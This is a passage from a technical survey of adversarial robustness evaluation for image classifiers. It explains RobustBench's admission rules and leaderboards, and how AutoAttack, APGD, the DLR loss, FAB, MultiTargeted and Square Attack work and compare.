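The second rule requires a deterministic model, one that always gives the same output for the same picture. This excludes defences such as mixup inference, which blends the input with randomly chosen pictures before classifying it. Random changes make the gradient noisy. Attackers usually respond by averaging it over many runs, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that this isn't always enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because whether a picture counts as robust depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a classifier labels an altered picture correctly 95% of the time, an attacker who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one wrong answer.

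Finally, RobustBench does not admit models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defense-GAN, for example, searches an image generator's possible outputs for the one closest to the input, and classifies that output instead. To get the gradient, an attacker would have to work backwards through every step of the search, which is difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Researchers normally attack such defences by writing a loss function by hand for each one, so a fixed test would be a poor measure of their robustness.

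The rules exclude some defences that may be good. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help to prove it, and that their restrictions might discourage research on such defences. They chose reliable scores over accepting more kinds of defence, but said they would relax the rules if someone found a dependable standard test for the excluded types. Their project description still contains all three restrictions.

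The rules make an attack less likely to fail on a listed model because of one of these devices, but they don't rule it out. MeanSparse passed the first rule because its networks have zero gradients only in places, yet AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness by about two points. AutoAttack also prints a warning when its result looks unreliable.

### Papers and checkpoints

A new entry needs a public paper or preprint that describes the method. The submitters must also share the checkpoint, the file with the trained weights, so that the organisers can run the attacks themselves. If the submitters ask to keep the checkpoint private, the model appears on the leaderboard but not in the Model Zoo, RobustBench's collection of downloadable models. A model can enter temporarily without a checkpoint if the submitters have run AutoAttack on it. The organisers mark such a score as unverified and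 may later remove it.

Several of the organisers have their own models on the leaderboard. This matters less than it would in a competition with private judging, because the attack code and most of the models are public, so anyone can repeat the evaluation.

### Budgets, columns and small differences

Each leaderboard has one fixed perturbation budget, so a model can't rank higher by choosing an easier one. The 2021 figures below come from Croce and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from Bunzel, who counted defended models that July.

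| Leaderboard | Budget | Test images | Entries in 2021 | Defended models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 63 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 14 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 5,000 | 6 | 30 |

Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. These tests have no attacker, and the score is the average accuracy over corruption types and severities.

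Each row on the L∞ leaderboard gives the model's rank, paper, clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and "best known robust accuracy". The remaining columns show whether the AutoAttack result may be unreliable, whether the model used extra data, its architecture and where the paper appeared.

Best known robust accuracy is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation on record, and it usually differs very little from the AutoAttack score. Gowal and colleagues also tested their largest network with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, and this lowered its score from 65.88% to 65.87%, a difference of one image. For one of Rebuffi and colleagues' networks, the difference was six images. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, but a model that nobody has examined closely keeps its AutoAttack score, so two models with the same best known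 accuracy may have had very different amounts of scrutiny.

The leaderboard's "extra data" column evidently covers real images from outside the training set but not synthetic ones. Carlini's *Initial Query* copies several leaderboard rows into a data-extraction exercise. The row for Peng and colleagues' network has a cross in this column, meaning no extra data, although a note beneath the paper's title mentions 50 million synthetic images.

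AutoAttack makes some random choices, but they hardly affect the score. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on one of Gowal and colleagues' smaller networks, and the standard deviation was 0.016 points, or fewer than two pictures in 10,000. On ImageNet, they found that using different versions of the same software could change a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, probably because the versions resized the images slightly differently. They fixed the versions and don't expect the ranking to change. However, 0.16 points is eight of the 5,000 photographs, and the current ImageNet leader is ahead of the second model by only six.

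### How active the board is

The CIFAR-10 L∞ board grew by 35 entries between the two counts, and the ImageNet board is five times its 2021 size. Growth seems to have stopped with the models of 2024, and work on the software seems to have stopped too. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists 31 March 2025 as the date of the last change to the code, which Croce and colleagues maintain, and 11 April 2025 as the date of the latest packaged release. As of February 2026, the code had not changed since, and nobody had opened an issue or proposed an edit in the previous 30 days.

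The website still describes the leaderboard as up to date and gives its size as "120+ models", while Bunzel counted 186 on the four boards above. Money is probably not the obstacle to updating it, since in 2021 storage cost $2 a month and the evaluations ran on servers that the research groups already had. Few people may be submitting models now, or nobody may have time to process them. In either case, the top entry is the best result that RobustBench has recorded, and a more robust model could exist elsewhere. The best known accuracies may also be out of date if researchers have found better attacks without submitting them.

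### What a rank compares

RobustBench ranks trained models, so a high rank doesn't show that the training method was better. Pan and Yao (2026) object in *FastAT Benchmark* that the leading entries differ in architecture, training length and use of generated images, and that these differences hide how much the training method contributed.

RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), each trained with 100 million generated images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, has a robust accuracy of 58.50%, compared with 63.38% for the WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for the largest, a WideResNet-70-16. The choice of network alone seems to account for this difference of more than seven points, which is enough to move a model from 36th to 12th place in the Model Zoo's list.

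Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods on the same small network for 100 passes through the data, without outside or generated pictures. Most of these methods save time by using a single attack step. On CIFAR-10, one of them, NuAT, reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,937 seconds of training, while ordinary PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% after 7,027 seconds. NuAT's score would put it near the bottom of RobustBench, even though it almost matched PGD training in less than half the time.

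This objection matters less for someone testing an attack, because the attack targets a particular set of weights, whether the model's robustness came from a clever method or a very large training set.

### The known ceiling on attack success

A leaderboard row also shows how often an attack could succeed without fooling the network on any new pictures. Peng and colleagues' network has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy, so it labels 9,327 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly at first and 7,107 after AutoAttack. The difference is 2,220 pictures with known adversarial examples, which is 22.2% of the test set and about 23.8% of the pictures the network first labels correctly.

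A new attack with the same budget can exceed that figure only by breaking at least one picture that AutoAttack did not. The undefended network at the bottom of the board labels 9,478 pictures correctly, and AutoAttack breaks every one of them, so an attack on it could reach a success rate of 100%. The same calculation for other models, using the accuracies in the Model Zoo's list, gives:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Known breakable, share of all images | Known breakable, share of correct images |
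|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under L2, current leader | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 76.52% | 0.00% | 76.5% | 100% |
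| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% | 29.1% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, current leader | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9% | 24.1% |

A success rate that looks poor on an undefended model can therefore be quite good on a robust one. If an attack that sees only the predicted label breaks 12% of the pictures that Peng and colleagues' network labels correctly, it breaks about half as many as AutoAttack, which has access to the weights and gradients. On the undefended network, an attack with the same 12% success rate would miss 88% of the pictures that AutoAttack can break.

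The ceiling on an attack's success rate depends on how a paper counts successes. Peng and colleagues' network mislabels 673 test pictures before any attack. If a paper counts every change of label, including a change from one wrong label to another, the rate over all pictures could reach 28.9% without the attack breaking any picture that AutoAttack doesn't. If it counts every wrong label, including those 673, the rate reaches 28.9% as soon as the attack matches AutoAttack.

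Measured robust accuracy also depends on which pictures are tested. In their tutorial, Croce and colleagues attack Carmon and colleagues' network on 50 test pictures. Ordinary PGD leaves it with 58% accuracy, and a version of AutoAttack with only two of the four attacks leaves it with 52%. The full AutoAttack leaves it with 59.53% on the whole test set. The weaker attacks produce lower accuracies only because those 50 pictures happen to be harder than average. Even with a random sample of 1,000, the share of breakable pictures for Peng and colleagues' network would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. A paper that uses a sample can avoid this problem by running AutoAttack on the same pictures and comparing the two results.

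The mix of classes in a sample also matters, because some classes are more robust than others. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy on deer images drops unusually far under L∞ attacks, though not under L2 attacks. A sample with many deer images would raise the success rate of almost any L∞ attack.

These ceilings show the best results known attacks have achieved at one budget, so they are the right comparison for a new attack. They are not proven limits, because they are based on upper bounds for robust accuracy.

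### Testing attacks on many models

Researchers commonly tested new L∞ attacks on two defended CIFAR-10 networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. Both had withstood years of scrutiny, but Croce and colleagues argue that repeated testing may have fitted some attacks to those two networks. The top attacks also differed very little on the leaderboard for Mądry and colleagues' network. The best beat the second by 0.03 percentage points and the second beat the third by 0.04, which is three and four images if each attack was run on the full test set.

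Such small differences are almost no evidence of how the attacks would compare on another model. An attack could rank first by fooling this network on three more pictures, yet do much worse against a network with a different architecture or activation function. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks on many models, and they built the Model Zoo partly for this purpose. A researcher can load a model with two lines of code and use its leaderboard score as a baseline.

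The Model Zoo now lists 75 defended CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ budget. In 2021 all the models were variants of ResNet and WideResNet, two related convolutional designs, but the collection now includes transformers. Some models were designed for more than a high score. HYDRA removes most of a network's connections to make it compact, and *Fast is better than free* (2020) aims to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. An attack that works well against all of these models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network.

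AutoAttack's main drawback is computing time. It took 11.8 hours on a single Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor, to evaluate one of Gowal and colleagues' medium-sized networks. At that rate, all 75 models would take more than five weeks. Robust models are the slowest to test because AutoAttack stops working on a picture once an attack succeeds.

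## AutoAttack and the attempts to improve on it

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test designed to have no settings for the user to choose. Until then, most papers on defences had relied on PGD or a weaker attack.

### Why ordinary PGD can fail

PGD moves each colour value by the same amount at every step. The attack keeps overshooting the best picture if this step size is too large, and may get stuck at a poor one nearby if it is too small. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on Mądry and colleagues' network and on the TRADES network, with seven step sizes from a hundredth of the perturbation budget to twice that budget. The loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, below the level that a better attack reached. Very small steps kept the loss rising for longer but gave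 no better result. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to a PGD attack's strength.

The second problem is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

Here z_i is the network's raw score, or logit, for class i, and p_i is the probability that the network computes from the scores. When the probability p_y of the correct class y is almost 1, the other probabilities are almost 0, so every term is also almost 0. In exact arithmetic this would do no harm, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. But networks normally run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 10^−45. If the correct class's score is at least 120 higher than every other score, the other classes have probabilities of about 10^−52 or less, which the computer stores as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD does not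 change the image.

Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They attacked 1,000 test pictures with 100 steps of PGD, using the original scores and then the scores divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. This division doesn't change which class comes first, so it can't change the network's true robustness. With the original scores, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the scores was enough to make the attack work much better.

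On the full test set, this network has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is enough to take a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement, a technique known as momentum:

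u = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + 0.75 (u − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η from the current image x_k. The second moves three quarters of the way from x_k to the result and adds a quarter of the previous update, to keep the attack from oscillating too much while the steps are still large.

At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

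- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 of the 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects an attack that keeps moving without improving on its best loss. The loss may rise on most steps, drop sharply on one, and climb again without beating its earlier best, which would satisfy the 75% rule indefinitely. After each halving, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and searches around it in smaller steps. If all eight checkpoints halve the step size, it falls from 16 colour levels to 1/16 of a level. A longer run also explores for longer before the first checkpoint, which comes at step 220 in a run of 1,000 steps.

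Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were defences that disrupted the gradients. On these, PGD did best with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which makes it closer to a random search.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

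An obvious replacement for cross-entropy is the margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct one. It becomes positive exactly when the network gives a wrong answer. But it still grows and shrinks with the scores, so extreme scaling could in principle cause trouble here too. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference between scores:

DLR = − (z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

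where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a network with four classes gives them scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The margin is 2, the denominator is 5 − 1 = 4, and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100, or adding 10 to each, makes no difference to it:

| Scores | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |
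| 500, 300, 100, 0 | about 10^−87, stored as 0 | −200 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it reaches 0 when the two highest class scores are equal. The denominator uses the third-highest score because using the second-highest would make the loss always −1, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

The choice of loss made more difference than the automatic step size. Averaged over the 43 networks, robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under PGD with its best fixed setting and 54.00% under APGD. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. The plain margin loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, at 49.46% with APGD, but it was 21 points worse on one network and never more than 5 points better on any.

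### The four attacks in sequence

The standard version of AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from a single starting point.
2. Targeted APGD, which tries to produce one chosen wrong class at a time. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture.
3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), with 100 steps for each of the same nine classes.
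4. Square Attack, a random search that reads only the class scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

Nine target classes cover all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes. Targeted APGD uses a version of the DLR loss that replaces the highest wrong score with the target's score z_t, and z_(3) with (z_(3) + z_(4))/2. Without the second replacement, the loss would always be −1 when the target is in third place.

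FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, while APGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. At each step, FAB treats the gap between the correct class's score and the target's as a linear function of the picture and finds the nearest point where the gap would be zero. If the gap is 2 and the absolute values of its gradient add up to 100, the estimate is an L∞ change of 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255. The network isn't linear, so FAB repeats the calculation from the new point. The picture counts as broken if the final change fits within the budget. The untargeted version needs the gradients of all the classes at every step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000.

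Each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. Carmon and colleagues' network labels 8,969 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Of these, 6,174 survive the first attack and 5,953 survive all four. When targeted APGD runs alone on the whole test set, 5,954 survive. For this network, the other three attacks together therefore succeed on one picture where targeted APGD fails. For Mądry and colleagues' network, they succeed on 24 such pictures.

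This order keeps the amount of computation low on weak networks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured computation in passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. AutoAttack needed 192 passes per picture on a CIFAR-10 network that it broke completely, and 6,691 on one of the most robust networks. The second figure works out at nearly 10,000 passes for each picture that survived, about half of them for Square Attack.

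### The 2020 study

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them presented at leading conferences. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of the 49 classifiers whose output involved no randomness. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one the defence's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, an attack that takes far more computation.

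The corrections changed which defences looked best. Zhang and Xu had reported a robust accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, and Wang and Zhang 66.9%, both higher than the 62.5% that Carmon and colleagues reported. AutoAttack reduced Zhang and Xu's figure to 36.45% and Wang and Zhang's to 26.93%, both well below the original Mądry network's 44.04%. Carmon and colleagues' network lost only about three percentage points. The defences that did best under AutoAttack were mostly variations on adversarial training.

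The study also shows why one attack isn't enough. One network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under targeted APGD. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any network, while APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Researchers have since looked for attacks that fool classifiers on more images or match AutoAttack's results with less computation.

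### Aiming at every wrong class

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, one of the strongest rivals to AutoAttack, a few months before AutoAttack appeared. MultiTargeted restarts PGD once for each wrong class and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score.

The MultiTargeted paper uses a simple example to explain why this helps. An attacker can move a one-dimensional input left or right. Moving right raises the score of class B, but never enough to overtake the correct class A. Moving left raises the score of class C, which does overtake A near the end of the allowed range. The margin loss uses whichever wrong class has the highest score at the current point, so an attack that starts on the right keeps moving right and fails. If half of the possible starting points lie on each side,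 at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one start for B and one for C, and always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues proved that one start per wrong class is always enough to find the best attack on a classifier that is linear throughout the allowed region. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear around individual pictures, and MultiTargeted worked well on them. On a much less linear network for handwritten digits, ordinary PGD did slightly better with the same amount of computation, because it could use more restarts with a single loss.

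On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 180 restarts of 1,000-step PGD left 44.51% of test images correctly classified. MultiTargeted left 44.05% with the same number of steps, and 44.03% when combined with some extra runs using the margin loss. AutoAttack, which also targets each class in turn, leaves 44.04%. The combined attack therefore broke one more image than AutoAttack, but it used up to 400,000 passes per image, compared with fewer than 10,000 for AutoAttack. On the TRADES network, the difference is also one image.

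### Choosing the attacks automatically

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses a program to choose the sequence of attacks. AutoAE starts with an empty list and a pool of existing attacks, including both forms of APGD, FAB and MultiTargeted. It repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the network on the most additional pictures per step. The resulting list is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible success rate for the same number of steps, but only on the network and pictures used to build it.

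Liu and colleagues built one list for L∞ attacks and one for L2, using 5,000 training pictures and fairly weak CIFAR-10 networks, and then ran them unchanged on 45 leading models from RobustBench. In 29 cases they got a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before. But the gains over AutoAttack were small. For the 20 CIFAR-10 networks under L∞, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.46 points, and half were at most 0.05 points, or five pictures. Gains on five ImageNet networks were larger, from 0.18 to 1.44 points. Most of the L2 results were identical to AutoAttack's.

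AutoAE's main advantage is that it needs less computation. Liu and colleagues limited each list to 1,000 steps, or roughly 2,000 passes, about a fifth of what AutoAttack uses on an image that withstands it. Shortening AutoAttack doesn't work as well. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version without FAB and with 40 steps per run instead of 100, which gives robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. This loss in attack strength is larger than any of AutoAE's gains on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

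Liu and colleagues also built a list specifically for the top CIFAR-10 network of the time, from the same pool of attacks, and reported that it lowered robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for their general list and 66.58% for AutoAttack. It is hard to see how rearranging the same attacks could break another 2,000 pictures, and the later tests described below found nothing similar on other leading networks. An error in the evaluation seems more likely than a real weakness of that size.

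### Comparing single attacks

If one attack is good enough, running several is less necessary. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes per picture. It compared the size of the change each attack needed on each picture with the smallest change found by any attack. An attack that always matched the best would score 100%.

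Targeted APGD came first under L∞, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. APGD is built for a fixed limit on perturbation size, so Cinà and colleagues had to run it repeatedly to find the smallest change that worked. This made it slow. It took 626 seconds on CIFAR-10, while PDPGD, which searches for the smallest change directly, took 285 seconds and scored 90.8%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports using several together.

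The choice of implementation also made a large difference. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code for untargeted APGD scored 39.1%, while another library's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy by default and the library used DLR. A third version, in the ART library, did badly on CIFAR-10 because it restarted five times and used up its passes too early. Testing a defence with "APGD" may therefore mean using a strong attack or a weak one, depending on the code.

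Other researchers have continued to change the loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between cross-entropy and DLR during a PGD run lowered robust accuracy by 1.39 points on average, and switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss lowered it by 1.05. Both attacks were compared with PGD using one loss, so the results don't show an improvement on AutoAttack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) re-examines the rounding errors in cross-entropy gradients. It also cites LAFEAT, an attack that uses the network's internal features, as evidence that a single attack can outperform an ensemble.

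Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed the Probability Margin Attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Its loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. The attack optimizes only one of these probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then optimizes the difference. They tested it on 29 of the top RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that it consistently did better than existing single attacks.

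However, the gradient of the probability margin vanishes when the correct class has a probability of almost 1, which is the same problem with cross-entropy that DLR was meant to solve. This matters little for the leading adversarially trained models, which are rarely so confident, but it makes the attack risky to use as the only test of an unfamiliar defence.

### Minimum-norm ensembles in 2026

Scionis and colleagues published the most recent of these comparisons in July 2026. They used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the network, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, while AutoAttack needs a new run for each. They built their ensembles much as AutoAE does, from a pool that included a minimum-norm version of APGD. They used 17 networks to choose the attacks and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 pictures for each network. The ensembles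 use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture, and each continues from the one before.

The table compares them with AutoAttack on some of the networks, at the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet under L∞, and at a budget of 3.0 for ImageNet under L2:

| Network and norm | AutoAttack | AutoAttack's passes per picture | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, joint most robust | 67.8% | 6,687 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
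| CIFAR-10, L∞, joint most robust | 67.8% | 6,691 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞, most robust | 53.9% | 5,347 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞, ensemble's worst result | 32.2% | 3,244 | 33.7% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, most robust | 77.1% | 7,566 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, L2, ensemble's best result | 20.3% | 2,204 | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Under L∞, the largest ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on the 13 test networks, leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Across all 30 networks, it never beat AutoAttack by more than half a point. The smallest ensemble came within one image in 1,000 of AutoAttack on the two most robust CIFAR-10 networks and used about 40% fewer passes. On weak networks, AutoAttack takes much less compute.

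The results are better under L2, with an average gain of 1.5 points on the 13 test networks, but none of those networks were trained against L2 attacks. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks used to build the ensembles were, and on these the largest ensemble either matched AutoAttack or was 0.1 points weaker. The gain therefore seems to come from testing networks against a kind of change they were not trained to resist, and it gives little reason to revise the scores on RobustBench's L2 leaderboard.

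For leading CIFAR-10 models under L∞, general-purpose white-box attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures by a tenth of a point or less. This agreement is good evidence that the scores are not badly wrong. But the attacks are not fully independent, because AutoAE and the minimum-norm ensembles both rely heavily on forms of APGD, so they could all miss a weakness like the one that BPDA exposed in MeanSparse. Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks and so can't reliably test defences that hide their gradients. For those cases, AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

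## Square Attack, a random search that reads class scores

Square Attack changes random square patches of a picture and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to a wrong answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues based it on random search, an optimisation method from 1963. Most earlier score-based attacks estimated the gradient, which takes many queries per step. Each Square Attack query instead tests a candidate picture that may itself be an adversarial example.

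### The algorithm

The attack tries to lower the margin between the correct class y and its nearest rival:

L(x̂) = f_y(x̂) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x̂)

This is the margin loss from the previous section with the opposite sign, so the attack succeeds when it falls below zero. The L∞ version works like this:

1. Divide the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, and separately for red, green and blue, choose at random whether to raise or lower the values by ε. Query the result.
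2. Pick a square at random from all the positions where it fits inside the picture.
3. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip every value to the perturbation budget and to the valid range for colours.
5. Query the new picture. Keep it if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous picture.
6. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

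The 2ε change in step 3 stays within the budget. After the striped start, every colour value is at one end of its allowed range, so a change of 2ε either moves it to the other end or pushes it out of range, in which case clipping puts it back. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful L∞ perturbations usually use the full budget on almost every value. The design leaves two choices per colour value instead of 17, although a CIFAR-10 picture still has about 10^925 combinations.

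The only setting is p, the share of pixels in the first square. For an image w pixels wide, the side of the square is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number and never less than 1. In a run of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. For a 32-by-32 image and p = 0.05, the first squares are 7 pixels wide, because √51.2 is about 7.2. The width shrinks to 5, 4, 3 and 2 pixels with the first four halvings, and from step 2,000 onwards the attack changes one pixel at a time.

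The table shows two steps of the attack on the pixel from the earlier PGD example (red 200, green 120, blue 4), under a budget of 8/255. One step uses a 7-pixel square and a later one uses a 5-pixel square, and both squares cover this pixel. The signs and margins are made up.

| | Red (192–208) | Green (112–128) | Blue (0–12) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 200 | 120 | 4 | 3.0 |
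| Striped start: +, −, + | 208 | 112 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 7-pixel square: −, −, + | 192 | 112, clipped from 96 | 12, clipped from 28 | 2.5, kept |
| 5-pixel square: +, +, − | 208 | 128 | 0, clipped from −4 | 2.2, discarded |

The first square lowers the margin from 2.6 to 2.5, so the attack keeps it. All 49 pixels in the square now have less red, less green and more blue than in the original, whatever their stripes were before. Suppose squares elsewhere then lower the margin to 2.1. The 5-pixel square would raise it to 2.2, so the attack discards that square and the pixel goes back to 192, 112 and 12.

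A square 7 pixels wide can go in 26 × 26 positions with eight combinations of signs, which gives 5,408 possible changes at each step. The attack makes only about ten tries at this size before the squares shrink. It can correct a bad early choice by covering it with a later square. SimBA, an earlier random search, can't do this because each of its steps is at right angles to all the others.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) call the change in margin from one candidate to the next the "one-step improvement signal". Square Attack uses only the sign of this signal, so lowering the margin by 0.001 counts as much as lowering it by 1, and multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't affect the search.

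AutoAttack runs Square Attack with different settings. Its first squares cover 80% of the picture, and it follows the timetable for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so on CIFAR-10 its squares are still about 4 pixels wide at the end (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021, *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*). The original method fits the whole timetable into the attacker's query budget. Yatsura and colleagues compared the two on 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. AutoAttack's version was ahead on all 16 after 500 queries, but the original was ahead on all 16 after 5,000, by 0.1 to 2.8 points.

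### Why squares of one colour work

The filters in a convolutional network often cover 3 by 3 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the values it covers by its weights and adds up the results. An attacker who changes each value by at most ε can change this sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights applied to the changed pixels. The attacker can therefore achieve the largest possible change only if they change every pixel under the filter.

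Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square or the shape closest to one gives a filter the most positions where it fits entirely within the changed pixels. A 3-by-3 filter fits inside a 7-by-7 square in 25 positions, but inside a 3-by-16 strip, which has almost the same area, in only 14. If the 49 pixels are scattered so that no full 3-by-3 block has changed, there are no such positions.

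This argument covers only the first layer, and it counts the positions where a large change is possible, whether or not one happens. For example, a filter that detects edges may have weights that add up to zero, so it responds to a uniform change only along the border of the square. The argument makes squares plausible, but the evidence that they work comes from experiments, including tests on three networks with dilated filters, which have gaps between the pixels they read. Square Attack fooled all three networks on every image, with 48 to 86 queries on average.

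Another reason to give each channel a single sign is that neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, as earlier work had observed. If the gradient is the same across a square of side h, a single sign makes the effects of all h² pixels add up. With a random sign for each pixel, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only about h times the effect of one pixel. For a square 7 pixels wide, a single sign has about seven times the effect of random signs. The change is equally likely to help or hurt the attack, but the attacker can discard changes that hurt it, so a larger effect is an advantage.

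### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a version of this search settles down. Let g be the function the attacker wants to lower, x_t the picture after t steps, and T the total number of steps. Then

min_t E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ (2 / (γC̃√T)) · ( g(x_0) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CM/2 )

Here E is an average over the random choices, M limits how quickly the gradient of g can change, γ sets the size of the updates, and C and C̃ describe how the updates are drawn. The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many queries halve it. With enough queries, the search should reach a point where the gradient is close to zero.

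The attack can fail even when the gradient is close to zero. The search may have reached a flat region where the margin is still well above zero, although an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. The proof also leaves out the clipping in step 4 and requires a smooth function, which excludes networks with ReLU units.

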